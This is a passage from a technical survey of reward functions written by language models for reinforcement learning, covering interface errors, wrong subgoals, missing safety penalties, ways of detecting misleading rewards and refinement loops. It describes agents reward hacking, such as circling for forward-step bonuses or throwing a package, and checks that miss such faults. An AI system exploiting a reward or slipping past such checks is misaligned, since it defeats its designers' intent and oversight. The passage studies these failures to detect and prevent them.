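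A later prompt documents the whole interface. It defines all seven actions, explains the three numbers for each visible square, and lists the nine `info` fields that the environment guarantees, with their types. An automatic check then found no undocumented fields or invalid action numbers in any function that the system accepted from three language models.

This was not just because the system rejected the bad functions. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 together produced 156 functions with no rejections. DeepSeek V4 Pro had 29 rejected attempts, but for other reasons: 14 had no function that the system could find, 11 imported forbidden modules, three returned the wrong kind of result, and one used a library name without defining it.

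The result still has limits. A check for invalid action numbers would not catch the first line in the table above, because 1 is a valid action with a different meaning. The new prompt also told the model to follow the documented meanings and to avoid repeated rewards, so the documentation may not account for all of the improvement. A small grid world is also easier to document than ManiSkill2, whose robots, jointed furniture and surfaces made of many points leave more room for confusion, though today's models may handle them better than GPT-4 did in 2023.

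Documentation can also give a field's type but leave its contents unclear. The prompt describes `event_text` only as a string. Haiku's first function for DoorKey-8×8, written from the basic prompt, searches that string for "opened door", a guess like the word "key" in the first section's example. The function also bases its holding bonus on a flag that it set when the agent picked up the key, so the agent could drop the key and still collect the bonus even if the documentation listed every field correctly.

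*Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of generated code in general, separates code errors from hallucinations by asking whether a perfect debugger could repair the program without changing what it refers to. A sorting program with a wrong boundary is an error, because the algorithm is real and the boundary can be corrected. A program that imports a module that doesn't exist is a hallucination, because someone has to replace the import. By this test, an invented `door_open` field is a hallucination, and a list of the real fields gives the model a replacement. The paper also warns that tests can miss a plausible but wrong constant or an ignored constraint.

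A fuller description is least likely to remove these errors from reward functions. A prompt can state that action 1 turns the agent, but nobody can state in advance how fast an untrained robot hand will throw an object. ProgressCounts, in the previous section, failed on two tasks for similar reasons. In one, the model guessed the range of an angle, and in the other it added a speed that didn't measure progress. Wang and colleagues ask the model in their fuller prompt to make sure the agent can reach the conditions for each bonus, but the model can't check this without running the environment. The functions Haiku wrote from that prompt had no detectable interface errors but still produced an average success rate of only 52.1% on KeyCorridor.

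Other assumptions are about what people want. For the four-legged robot in the first section, more detail about its joints wouldn't have settled which way up the user wanted it to lie.

### Removing the event descriptions

More information about the environment can also lead to worse rewards. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing `event_text` from both the prompt and the reward function's input. The model then had to infer events from the agent's position, what it was carrying and the step count. Each condition had five training runs, with up to three rounds of refinement and separately generated reward functions.

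When event descriptions were removed, success on DoorKey-8×8 fell from 96.6% to 94.4%, a difference well within chance, while success on KeyCorridor rose from 55.2% to 86.8%. Wang and colleagues read the generated functions and suggest that event descriptions can lead the model to write over-specific rules. Without them, the model relied more on position and on what the agent carried. This explanation is plausible because a rule that depends on one exact message misses any other sign of the same progress.

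The 31.6-point gap between runs with and without event descriptions is weak evidence. Individual runs with the descriptions had a standard deviation of 41 points, so the average of five has a standard error of about 18, and the other condition adds more uncertainty. The main experiment also used event descriptions on KeyCorridor, and its ten runs averaged 86.7%, almost exactly the result without them. Smaller reruns of the standard system gave 71%, 53% and 40%. It's hard to know which of these figures is typical, so the test supports only the conclusion that the system can work without event descriptions.

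### Rewards for the wrong subgoal

A model can understand every field and still send the agent to the wrong object. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Andres and colleagues (2024), in *Words as Beacons*, studied this in six MiniGrid environments. They showed a language model the whole map at the start of an episode and asked it to list the objects the agent should reach, in order. The reward came from a fixed formula rather than code written by the model. For each subgoal, the agent received 0.2 × (1 − t/T), where t is the number of steps it took and T is the limit for the episode.

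Asking a model before each of many thousands of episodes would have been slow, so the researchers collected subgoals for 1,000 levels of each environment and compared them with correct lists. During training they generated subgoals with errors at the measured rate, for example by replacing the right object with another one in the level. Most of the results therefore show how agents learn from simulated mistakes, though the rates come from real models.

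In a large version of KeyCorridor, Qwen 1.5 named the right object for 95.9% of subgoals, Llama 3 for 93.2%, and a smaller DeepSeek model for 76.2%. DeepSeek got the complete list right in only 536 of 1,000 levels. Yet the agents that trained with DeepSeek's error rate did best. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues guess that some of the wrong objects were closer than the right ones, so the agents earned small rewards sooner and learned to follow the subgoals. They didn't test this explanation, and the comparison rests on five runs per model.

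The formula also limits the damage from a wrong subgoal. Each subgoal gives a reward only once, so three subgoals add at most 0.6, while completing the task earns nearly 1. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues kept the weight at 0.2 because a larger weight made agents depend too much on subgoals that might be wrong.

A wrong subgoal does more harm when the agent can't reach it, because the next subgoal becomes active only after the agent has reached the current one. If the model lists a key of the wrong colour, the agent can still collect it and move on, but if the model gives the coordinates of a wall, the agent can never get there and loses every later subgoal reward in that episode. In the large KeyCorridor, agents failed to learn even from correct coordinates because walls blocked the direct way to the target.

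In a further test with Llama's subgoals, agents that were rewarded for reaching the subgoals but couldn't see them learned about as well as agents that had both. Agents that saw the subgoals but got no reward for reaching them failed in the harder environments. The agents therefore don't need the language model's subgoals after training, so a wrong subgoal at that stage can't mislead them.

### Safety constraints that nobody wrote down

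The instruction "Put cube A on cube B" leaves out that the robot shouldn't slam the cube down, hit the table or strain its own motors. People take this for granted, and a simulator usually lets the robot do these things without consequences. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) warns that language models can write reward functions that seem plausible but are unsafe, with potentially severe results in physical systems, and recommends that humans approve reward changes where safety is critical.

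*SLAC* (2025), a method for training real robots, gives an idea of what may be missing. It adds a safety reward during training in simulation, before the robot learns its task in the real world. This reward penalises large actions, abrupt changes of action, collisions and excessive force. The researchers found they could use the same four penalties for all their environments and tasks, so a designer may not need to invent new ones each time.

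GPT-4's first function for stacking cubes has none of the four safety terms. It rewards the robot for reaching the cube, gripping it, bringing it to the right place and leaving it there at rest. A robot that drops the cube from a small height can earn as much at the end as one that sets it down gently. One of GPT-4's other functions, for pushing a chair, does penalise large actions and tilting the chair. Language models aren't alone in leaving out safety terms, since the expert's chair function also has no penalty for force or collisions, and its penalty for large actions has a weight of only one millionth. Xie and colleagues don't measure how roughly the trained robots moved, so their work doesn't show whether the omissions led to dangerous behaviour.

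Adding a collision penalty doesn't guarantee that the robot will avoid collisions, because the penalty is only one part of the total reward. Suppose a robot can finish in 50 steps by going around an obstacle, or in 40 by knocking against it at step 20. With a success reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted reward at the start is 0.065 higher for the shortcut. If the collision penalty is below about 0.078, the shortcut still has the higher return. A very large penalty can teach the robot to avoid moving near anything, like the agent in the previous section that never practised crossing the lava.

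Another approach keeps the safety rules out of the reward. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents (language models that write and test programs) develop rewards for real robots. They get a few minutes of recorded successes and failures and write code that tells the two apart, so they have evidence of what success looks like. For inserting a pin, the reward checks visual alignment, the height of the gripper and an estimate of force. For threading a zip tie, the code uses two camera views because a failed attempt can look successful from one. Separate safety limits restrict where and how the robot can move. If the robot breaks one, the attempt counts as a failure and the robot resets.

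Ending the episode when a robot breaks a limit works with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, because the robot loses its chance of earning anything. It would be much less useful with GPT-4's function for opening a drawer, which starts from −10 at every step and adds to that as the robot makes progress. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, which Xie and colleagues used with soft actor-critic, 50 steps at −10 add up to about −185, while a robot that broke a limit on its first step would get only −10. If we ignore the function's other terms, the robot would do far better by breaking a limit at once than by opening the drawer.

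## How a misleading reward can be detected

Most of the faulty reward functions in the previous sections run without an error, so someone has to look for the fault. Checking the code takes the least effort because it needs no training. A probe run takes more, but it shows whether the agent succeeds more often as it earns more reward. Watching the trained agent takes the most effort, and it can expose faults that don't show up in the success rate.

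### Checking the code

Running reward functions on dummy inputs catches those that crash. In *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested several methods on 12 simulated robot tasks and found that the code failed for 48% of the functions from Text2Reward, 17% from Eureka and 12% from their own system, CARD. Text2Reward's researchers had reported a rate of only about 10%, but Sun and colleagues used partly different tasks and a newer version of GPT-4. The faulty code often used undefined variables or didn't follow the template. The lowest rate, 6%, came from a method in which the model only sets the weights of terms that people have written.

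When a function crashes, CARD discards it and prompts the model for a new one. Other systems send the error message back to the model, but Sun and colleagues warn that a model repairing an error may also change the logic. The repaired function would then run but reward something else.

A reader can also check the size of a repeated reward without running anything. In DoorKey at γ = 0.99, any reward above about 0.01 per step can make finishing the worse choice, as the section on small rewards showed. This check is difficult because it isn't always clear from the code how often the agent will meet the condition for the reward.

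### Testing each term separately

Most generated reward functions add up several terms, and a fault in one of them can be hard to see in the total. In *Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2024) therefore had GPT-4o write one term for each requirement and examined the terms one at a time. In their task, simulated mobile agents collect data from a network of nodes. They must avoid collisions, stay inside a border, reach each node before its data overflows, and save energy.

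When a term doesn't meet its requirement, the model gets a second prompt, the *reward critic*, with instructions to list possible reasons for the failure, review the environment's code and the requirement, and then write a corrected term. The first versions had errors such as wrong distances to the border and wrong signs, and one round of feedback per term corrected them.

The researchers then planted an error by changing a minus sign to a plus sign in the collision term, so that the agents earned reward for colliding. The reward critic corrected it. For comparison, the researchers gave the model the whole function and its training results at once, as Eureka does. The model changed only the weights of the terms, even when they told it in the prompt that the code contained errors.

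Testing each term separately works better here because an error in a small term barely changes the total reward. Suppose a collision adds 1 when it should subtract 1, while the term for reaching nodes varies between −20 and 20 per episode. The total then depends almost entirely on the nodes, so the wrong sign is hard to notice. A test of the collision term alone needs only two made-up states that are identical except for the collision, and it checks that the state with the collision gets the lower reward.

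The evidence for the critic is thin, since it comes from one custom task and one planted error. Some training also seems to be needed before the critic can be used, because the verdict on whether a term meets its requirement is based on a summary of the training logs.

Some faults appear only when the terms are added together. The forward-step reward in DoorKey and the proximity term in the first section's example would each pass a separate test, because the first rewards forward steps as intended and the second rises with every square closer to the goal. In a separate step, Xie and colleagues have the model estimate typical values for the terms and choose weights that put them on the same scale. But a term the agent earns on every step can still outweigh one it earns only once.

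### Ranking recorded episodes

A *trajectory* is a step-by-step record of an episode. Anyone with some trajectories can calculate the total reward a new reward function gives each one, without training an agent. If the function gives bad trajectories more reward than good ones, it is probably misleading.

Take the function that adds 0.02 for every forward action in DoorKey-8×8, and three trajectories, with γ = 0.99 and no turns on the way:

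| Trajectory | Steps | Return | Return per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: solves the puzzle in 30 forward moves | 30 | 1.24 | 0.041 |
| B: opens the door after 20 forward moves, then turns on the spot | 640 | 0.36 | 0.0006 |
| C: walks forward until time runs out | 640 | 2.00 | 0.003 |

A person would rank them A, B, C, since B at least opened the door. The return ranks them C, A, B. Only one of the three pairs, A and B, is in the right order, so the test detects the fault.

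The return per step ranks the trajectories A, C, B. The successful trajectory is first, and only B and C are in the wrong order. A test that uses this average and only compares successes with failures would accept the function, although an agent that maximises its return will learn to walk forever.

CARD tests a reward function by comparing successful trajectories with failed ones. The function passes the strict version of the test if every successful trajectory has a higher return per step than every failed one. In practice, Sun and colleagues calculate how often a successful trajectory has the higher return per step, and accept the function if the share is above 0.8. They divide by the number of steps because episodes often end at success, so failed trajectories are longer and can collect more reward through length alone. But in DoorKey, walking earns more reward than finishing because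 of that extra length, so dividing by the number of steps hides the fault.

Relying on the average can also mean rejecting a sound reward function. Suppose the reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal, the discount factor is 0.99, and the agent starts five squares away. If it walks straight to the goal, it gets −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0, for a return of −9.9 and an average of −1.98 per step. If it stops one square short and waits there until step 100, its return is −69.4 but its average is −0.69. The average therefore favours waiting, although the return correctly favours arriving. The two measures rank behaviours the same way when all episodes have the same length, so this problem only affects tasks where episodes can end early.

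CARD needs at least one success and one failure to compare, which limits its use on tasks with sparse rewards. It gets its trajectories by training an agent on the first reward function without testing that function first. After each rewrite, it scores the stored trajectories with the new function. If the function fails this test, CARD skips the training run and sends the language model the share of correct comparisons and the details of two trajectories.

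In one example, a robot had to unlock a door. The first rewrite rewarded the robot for being near the lock, gripping it and rotating it, but had no term for unlocking the door. The model then received feedback from the ranking test and added a reward of 10 for success.

This test can save at most one of three training runs per task. Sun and colleagues allowed two rewrites of the reward function, and an agent must still be trained on the first version to supply trajectories and on the last to produce the final agent. The measured saving is in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. CARD used about 14,000 tokens per task and Eureka about 663,000, mostly because CARD queries the model three times and Eureka 96 times.

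A ranking test also depends on which trajectories it includes. Without trajectory C, the forward-step function would have passed even on returns, because no trajectory would have shown an agent walking in circles. The test is therefore better at catching faults that an agent has already exploited than at predicting new ones.

Passing the test also does not mean that the reward will help the agent learn. MiniGrid's own reward passes because it gives A more than B and C, but agents trained on it alone solved DoorKey-8×8 in only 2.3% of episodes.

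### Filtering rewards for a racing game

Trajectory ranking could save much more when each training run is long. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Michel Ma et al., 2025) trained agents to win races in the game Gran Turismo 7 while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. No simple test of success covers all of that, so GPT-4.1 ranked trajectories by preference. It compared the driving data and video of two trained agents at a time and chose the better agent.

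In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions. A filter kept the five that agreed best with the preferences collected so far, using the *trajectory alignment coefficient*:

σ = (2P − N) / N

Here N is the number of preferences and P is the number that the reward function agrees with. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement, −1 for complete disagreement, and about 0 for random rewards. For the three DoorKey trajectories, using returns gives a coefficient of (2 × 1 − 3)/3 = −0.33. Ma and colleagues, like CARD, use the average reward per step, which gives (2 × 2 − 3)/3 = 0.33.

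A full training run took about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The researchers trained each candidate for a fifth of that, or about two days, so rejecting five candidates saved about ten days of machine time per round.

But the filter probably chose little better than chance. It had no preferences to rank with in the first round. Each round then added ten, one for each pair of the five trained agents, so the filter never had more than 30 preferences, from only 15 agents. When Ma and colleagues pooled 400 preferences from all their experiments, the coefficient needed about 100 of them to predict comfortably better than chance which agents GPT-4.1 would prefer. They conclude that the filter was unlikely to have helped much. The number needed may be higher than 100, because the 400 preferences used to test the coefficient included those used to calculate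 it.

GPT-4.1's preferences were fairly good. It agreed with people familiar with the game on 74% of comparisons, and those people agreed with each other on 79%. When GPT-4.1 had only the video, its agreement with them fell to 63%.

### Comparing reward with success during training

Once an agent is training, a more direct sign of a misleading reward is that the agent earns a lot of it but rarely completes the task. Wang and colleagues turned this into automatic rules, which they apply after each probe run. The mean reward is the average shaped reward per episode.

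| Warning | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking (high reward without success) | Mean reward above 0.5 and success rate below 20% |
| Weak shaping | Mean reward below 0.1 and success rate below 10% |
| Plateau | Success rate between 10% and 70%, more than 1,000 episodes, and an improvement of less than 5 percentage points |

The first rule is meant to detect reward flooding, and it fits the agent that learned to walk in circles in DoorKey-8×8. That agent's success rate was about 5%, but if 80% of its 640 actions were forward moves, it earned a reward of about 10 per episode from them.

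The rule misses milder cases. It would not have caught the bonus for holding the key, because that agent's success rate in the probe run was 29%, above the 20% limit.

The check can also give a false alarm when the agent is learning well. Suppose a function follows the prompt's advice and gives one-time bonuses of 0.3 for the key and 0.3 for the door. An agent that opens the door in every episode but has found the goal in only 15% of them earns more than 0.6 and triggers a warning of reward hacking, though it may only need more training. An agent that always collects a key bonus of 0.2 and never opens the door triggers no warning, because its reward is between the two thresholds.

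Wang and colleagues tested the first rule by removing it. Over three training runs, the average success rate on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%. They suggest that the rule had been giving false alarms, which led the language model to rewrite working functions. On DoorKey-8×8, the success rate barely changed, from 93% to 95%. They kept the rule partly because, they say, it offers a modest safeguard on UnlockPickup, but the success rate there was 21% with the rule and 25% without it.

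The effect of removing the plateau rule makes the false-alarm explanation less certain. The rule needs more than 1,000 episodes and the probe runs had only 500, so it could never have fired. Yet when the researchers removed it, success on KeyCorridor fell from 71% to 18%. Since success changed by 53 points after the removal of a rule that did nothing, a change of 29 points could also be chance.

The other result comes from varying the reward threshold, with up to five runs per setting. On KeyCorridor, average success fell from 74% at a threshold of 0.3 to 53% at 0.5 and 48% at 1.0. On DoorKey-8×8, it rose from 80% to 94% and then 99% over the same thresholds. A higher threshold makes the rule fire less often, so it should have raised success on KeyCorridor if false alarms were the problem there. However, individual runs on KeyCorridor varied so much that the differences between its averages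 don't mean much, and no threshold was clearly best for both tasks.

The length of the probe run also matters. With 800 episodes instead of 500, success on KeyCorridor rose from 40% to 100% over three runs. On DoorKey-8×8, cutting the probe run to 300 episodes lowered success from 100% to 67%, because one of the three runs failed completely. A short run gives the rules less evidence, and an agent that looks stuck after 300 episodes may just be learning slowly.

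A warning based on totals also doesn't show which term is at fault. CARD's reports to the language model include the cumulative value of each term during training. In the DoorKey example, such a report would show about 10 per episode from forward moves and less than 0.05 from success, so the line that rewards forward moves would be the obvious one to examine.

### When the task has no success signal

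The rules failed completely on HalfCheetah and Hopper, the running and hopping tasks, because the program always recorded a success rate of zero while the mean reward was about 2,000. The reward-hacking rule therefore fired after every probe run, regardless of the reward function, and the language model responded by removing terms that had been helping the robot.

Wang and colleagues replaced the success rules for these tasks with a comparison of the first and second halves of the probe run. If the average return in the second half is less than 90% of the average in the first, the model receives a warning that the return is declining. If the two averages differ by less than 5%, it receives a warning that the return has stagnated. They also wrote a new prompt for these tasks that leaves out the success rate and suggests bonuses for speed and stability.

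The false alarms stopped, but the robots didn't clearly improve:

| Condition | HalfCheetah return | Hopper return |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 1,864 | 453 |
| One-shot generation | 2,190 | 485 |
| Refinement with the success rules | 2,040 | 525 |
| Refinement with the return trend | 2,215 | 472 |

The last row averages six runs, and the others average ten. On HalfCheetah, the new rules did about as well as one-shot generation, and on Hopper they did slightly worse than the faulty rules. The Hopper agent mainly needed more training. Without any shaping, its return reached 882 when the researchers trained it for 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000.

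A return trend also can't replace a measure of success. If the return comes from the reward function being tested, it will rise as the agent gets better at exploiting a fault. In DoorKey, the return of the agent walking in circles would rise until its circling stopped improving.

### Watching what the agent does

A success rate can be high even though the agent ignores part of its instructions. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated humanoid robot that has to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. Trained with a reward function from Eureka, the robot threw the package to the target. The benchmark counts this as success, so the rules that compare reward with success would not have raised a warning.

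The Reward Design Agent uses a vision-language model, GPT-5, to review what the robot does. GPT-5 first divides the instruction into subtasks, such as placing both hands on the package. After the robot has trained with a reward function, GPT-5 receives videos of several episodes and the reward logged for each subtask. It scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and writes a reason for the score. The system keeps the reward function with the highest average score, and GPT-5 uses the written reasons to revise it.

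In one round of the package task, the robot pushed the box by leaning its upper body against it. The subtask for hand contact scored 0.5 in the review, with a note that the contact was weak. A success rate would not have shown this. The note also helped identify a fix, and the model changed the code so that the robot earned reward for moving the box forward only while both hands touched it.

Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate, on a five-point scale, how well the agents in videos followed their instructions, then converted the ratings to an alignment score from 0 to 1. Early in the search on the package task, the robot delivered the package every time but had an alignment score of only 0.30. By the last round, the score was 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

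Across four humanoid tasks, the average alignment score was 0.70 for the Reward Design Agent and 0.47 for Eureka. The agent's success rate was 42%, slightly below Eureka's, and Lee and colleagues say that their main contribution is alignment with the instructions rather than raw success. The gap was much smaller on 12 simpler tabletop tasks, at 0.95 against 0.87, since there are fewer ways to lift a cube that meet the goal but ignore the instruction.

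The weak point of this evaluation is its judge, GPT-4.1, which rated the agents from videos and the instruction. In the Gran Turismo study, the same model's judgments agreed least with people's when it was given only video. Judging a race differs from judging whether a robot threw a box, so the humanoid scores may be more reliable, but a difference of a few hundredths between two methods probably means little.

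The Gran Turismo study also compared feedback from a person with feedback from a language model. In both conditions, GPT-4.1 chose the best agent of each round, and either one of the researchers or a language model described what was wrong with its driving. Because some agents had gained an advantage through illegal shortcuts, Ma and colleagues checked whether the final agents stayed within limits on time spent touching other cars and time spent off the course. All ten agents did with the person's feedback, compared with three out of ten with the model's. The model's descriptions seem to have left out faults that a person noticed, or at least to have conveyed them less usefully.

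Reviewing behaviour also takes a lot of computation, because an agent must first be trained on each reward function. The Reward Design Agent trains four or eight agents per round for five rounds. A review of a few episodes can miss an occasional fault.

### Errors that do no harm

Every method so far looks for a difference between what the reward function rewards and what people want. But a reward function with many errors can still train a good agent, as the backflip example in the previous section shows. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using a mathematical model of how language models learn from rewards. It classifies errors as harmful, benign or beneficial by their effect on the true reward during training.

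In the simplest version of their model, each possible answer gains or loses probability according to

probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

A wrong reward can therefore be harmless in two cases. If the model almost never gives the answer, the first factor is tiny and the error has little effect. If the wrong reward is below the average reward the model already gets, the second factor is negative and the answer normally becomes less likely, which does no harm unless it was the best answer.

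More surprisingly, an error in the reward can be beneficial. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time, a partly correct one 9% of the time and a fully correct one 1% of the time, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.055. Multiplying each answer's probability by the amount its reward exceeds this average gives 0.09 × 0.445 = 0.040 for the partly correct answer and 0.01 × 0.945 = 0.009 for the fully correct one. Training on these true rewards therefore favours the partly correct answer at first, by more than four to one, and Shang and colleagues prove that a model can stay stuck near such an answer for an arbitrarily long time.

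Suppose the reward function wrongly gives the partly correct answer 0. The average reward falls to 0.01, the push on the partly correct answer becomes slightly negative, and the push on the fully correct answer is 0.010. The reward function is less accurate, but it steers the model away from the partly correct answer.

This result doesn't mean that designers should remove DoorKey's key bonus. The proof assumes that training uses exact averages over all possible answers, so even a very rare correct answer contributes. A DoorKey agent learns only from the episodes it has tried, so without the key bonus it may have nothing to learn from. The proof also assumes that each answer is a single choice, whereas a DoorKey agent makes hundreds of choices per episode.

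The harm a misleading reward does depends on the agent as well as on the reward function. A ranking test counts every wrongly ordered pair of behaviours equally, including pairs that the agent will never try. A low score can therefore come from many harmless errors, and a function with a high score can still fail if its one error rewards something the agent does all the time. To account for this, Shang and colleagues designed new ranking measures for language models. These usually predicted performance after training better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

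A benign error can become harmful as training continues. In the proof for rare answers, the limit on how common the answer can be shrinks exponentially with the length of training. A loophole that an agent almost never finds in a probe run of 500 episodes may therefore still matter in a full run of 3,000.

Comparing a generated reward function with an expert's doesn't reliably show whether it is misleading either. Ma and colleagues measured how closely their generated rewards matched the expert-designed rewards for GT Sophy, a racing agent that beats top human players. Agents trained on closer matches tended to finish only slightly better, with a correlation of −0.18 between the match and finishing place, where a lower place is better.

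## How well rewriting the reward from training results works

In refinement, the language model that wrote a faulty reward function also repairs it, using the results of a training run. The loop that Wang and colleagues tested in MiniGrid has five steps:

1. The model writes a reward function from the task description, and the sandbox checks that it runs.
2. A new agent trains with the function for 500 episodes.
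3. If the agent's success rate is at least 95%, the rewriting stops.
4. Otherwise the model receives its own code, the success rate, the mean reward and any automatic warnings, and writes a new function. The loop then returns to step 2.
5. After at most three rewrites, a fresh agent trains with the latest function for the full 3,000 episodes.

The third rewrite goes into full training without a probe run. The loop also uses the latest function even if an earlier one did better.

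A success rate of 95% is hard to reach in 500 episodes, so the loop often rewrites functions that already work. Wang and colleagues ran it 60 times with three language models, and only two runs stopped early. DeepSeek V4 Pro's first ten functions for DoorKey-8×8 averaged 99.5% success after full training, yet the loop rewrote each three times. The average afterwards was 99.6%, so rewriting did no harm in that case.

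### The first and last DoorKey functions

Earlier sections described parts of one refinement run on DoorKey-8×8. These are the main differences between its first and last functions:

| Part of the function | First version | Last version |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the door | 0.25, once | 0.3, once |
| Holding the key | 0.01 per step | No reward |
| Slow progress | −0.02 per step after 80% of the allowed steps | Penalty after 60 steps without movement |
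| Agent's position | Not used | Progress through the rooms resets the count of idle steps |

Success rose from 29% in the first probe run to 99% after full training, but not all of this gain came from the new code, because the final agent also trained for six times as many episodes.

The automatic warnings cannot have prompted these changes. The three probe runs had success rates of 29%, 67% and 78%, and no warning is triggered at those rates in a run of 500 episodes.

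Every rewriting prompt gives the model the same list of common faults. The list includes a rule against bonuses at every step and a suggestion to track the agent's position, and the model's first rewrite followed both.

### Success rates across the tasks

The main experiment compared refinement with one-shot generation, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and ten runs per figure.

| Task | No shaping | One-shot | Refined | Human designer |
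|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On DoorKey-8×8, the average one-shot success rate was 58.3%, but hardly any single run scored near that average. The standard deviation was 47 points, about what would result if six agents solved nearly every episode and four solved almost none. After refinement, the standard deviation was 3 points. Refinement therefore seems to have helped mainly by replacing the reward functions that failed completely.

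The gain was largest on KeyCorridor, where the refined functions did far better than the human designer's. The standard deviation was still 28.5 points after refinement, so some runs went badly. The gains over one-shot generation on both tasks were still statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

In LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best with no shaping. Refinement recovered 16 of the 26 points lost to one-shot shaping in LavaGap, and about half of the smaller loss in FourRooms. The loop never trains an agent on the task reward alone, so the model gets no evidence that agents might do better without shaping. A single unshaped run for comparison would provide that evidence.

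Refinement also didn't help on the hardest tasks, BlockedUnlockPickup and MultiRoom-N6, where success rates stayed below 1% in every condition. If an agent never succeeds in a probe run, its success rate can't show whether the new function is better than the old one.

On the two reaching tasks, refined functions scored slightly lower than one-shot functions on Reacher (73.7% vs. 77.0%) but higher on FetchReach (12.8% vs. 7.5%). Refinement brought no clear gain on HalfCheetah or Hopper, as described in the previous section.

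### Rewriting without descriptions of the faults

A language model might improve a function simply because it gets another try. To test this, Wang and colleagues ran the loop with only the success rate and mean reward as feedback. They removed the warnings and the fixed list, told the model that the results were suboptimal, and asked it to write a better function. In a second control, they restored the fixed list but not the warnings.

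| Feedback to the model | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, fixed list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Numbers and fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |

When the model rewrote its reward functions using only numbers as feedback, success on KeyCorridor was no higher than with no shaping, and lower than with one-shot functions, which the model never rewrote. The same happened on UnlockPickup, where success was 6.8%, compared with 15.8% for one-shot functions. The three rewrites therefore didn't help on these tasks, and may have made the functions worse.

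The fixed list accounts for most of the difference on KeyCorridor. Adding it raised success by 59 points, with a 95% interval from 32 to 84. The warnings added another 16 points, but the interval for that gain is −14 to 47, so their true effect could be zero or negative.

On DoorKey-8×8, the apparent effect of the warnings comes almost entirely from one run, in which the agent succeeded in 1% of episodes with the fixed list alone and in 100% with the warnings. The other nine runs with the list alone must have averaged about 97%, almost the same as the full system's success rate. The warnings may have improved that one run, or the model may have written a better function by chance.

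The 86.7% on KeyCorridor is also an unusually good result for this loop. Smaller reruns of the standard version averaged between 35% and 71%. Even the lowest is well above 11.5%, so descriptions of common faults probably help. But the 70.7% without warnings is as good as the best rerun, so there is little evidence that the warnings add anything.

### Training for longer or choosing the best of three

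Refinement uses more training than one-shot generation because it adds three probe runs of 500 episodes to the full run of 3,000. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the other agents for the same total of 4,500 episodes.

On DoorKey-8×8, another 1,500 episodes of training made almost no difference. Agents without shaping reached 4.7%, and agents with one-shot functions stayed at 57.9%. If an agent has learned to collect the wrong reward, more training with the same reward function keeps reinforcing that behavior.

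On KeyCorridor, agents without shaping reached 12.9%, while agents with one-shot functions rose from 31.2% to 54.8%, closing about two fifths of the gap to agents with refined functions. Part of this rise could be chance, because individual runs in the original one-shot condition had a standard deviation of 37 points. The rise still suggests that some of the one-shot functions were slow rather than misleading.

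The episodes used for probe runs can also be used for a simpler method in which the model never repairs a reward function. Wang and colleagues had the model write three separate functions, tested each in a 500-episode probe run, and trained a new agent in full with the best one.

Simple probability predicts how well this should work. If each function works with probability p, and the probe run always identifies a working one, then at least one of the three works with probability

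1 − (1 − p)³

On DoorKey-8×8, setting p to the one-shot success rate of 58.3% gives a predicted success rate of 92.7%, close to the measured 92.3%. On KeyCorridor, p = 31.2% gives a prediction of 67.4%, but the measured rate was 60.1%, perhaps because a short probe run sometimes leads to the wrong choice of function.

Refinement averaged higher on both tasks, at 97.6% and 86.7%, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both methods scored 24.3% on UnlockPickup. On DoorKey-8×8, writing three functions and keeping the best therefore achieves most of what refinement does, without requiring the model to understand what went wrong.

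### The same prompt for one attempt and for refinement

Another problem with the main comparison between one-shot generation and refinement is that only the refinement prompt included the list of common faults. The refined functions therefore benefited from better instructions as well as from training results.

Wang and colleagues removed this difference in a further experiment. They used their fuller prompt, which documents the whole interface and advises against repeated rewards. They ran ten pairs of agents, with the same random seed within each pair. One agent trained in full with the first function, and the other trained with the model's refined version of it.

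| Model and task | First function | Refined | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 | −5.5 to 43.8 |
| Haiku 4.5, KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 | −40.3 to 30.5 |
| Opus 5, DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 | −0.3 to 26.7 |
| Opus 5, KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 | 3.7 to 29.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 | −0.8 to 1.3 |
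| DeepSeek V4 Pro, KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 | −25.1 to 51.9 |

With the better prompt, Haiku's first functions did about 21 points better on both tasks than in the main experiment. On DoorKey-8×8, that is roughly half the improvement that had seemed to come from refinement.

Five of the six differences favour refinement, but none is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The correction is needed because six tests at the 5% level have about a 26% chance of at least one false positive, if the tests are independent.

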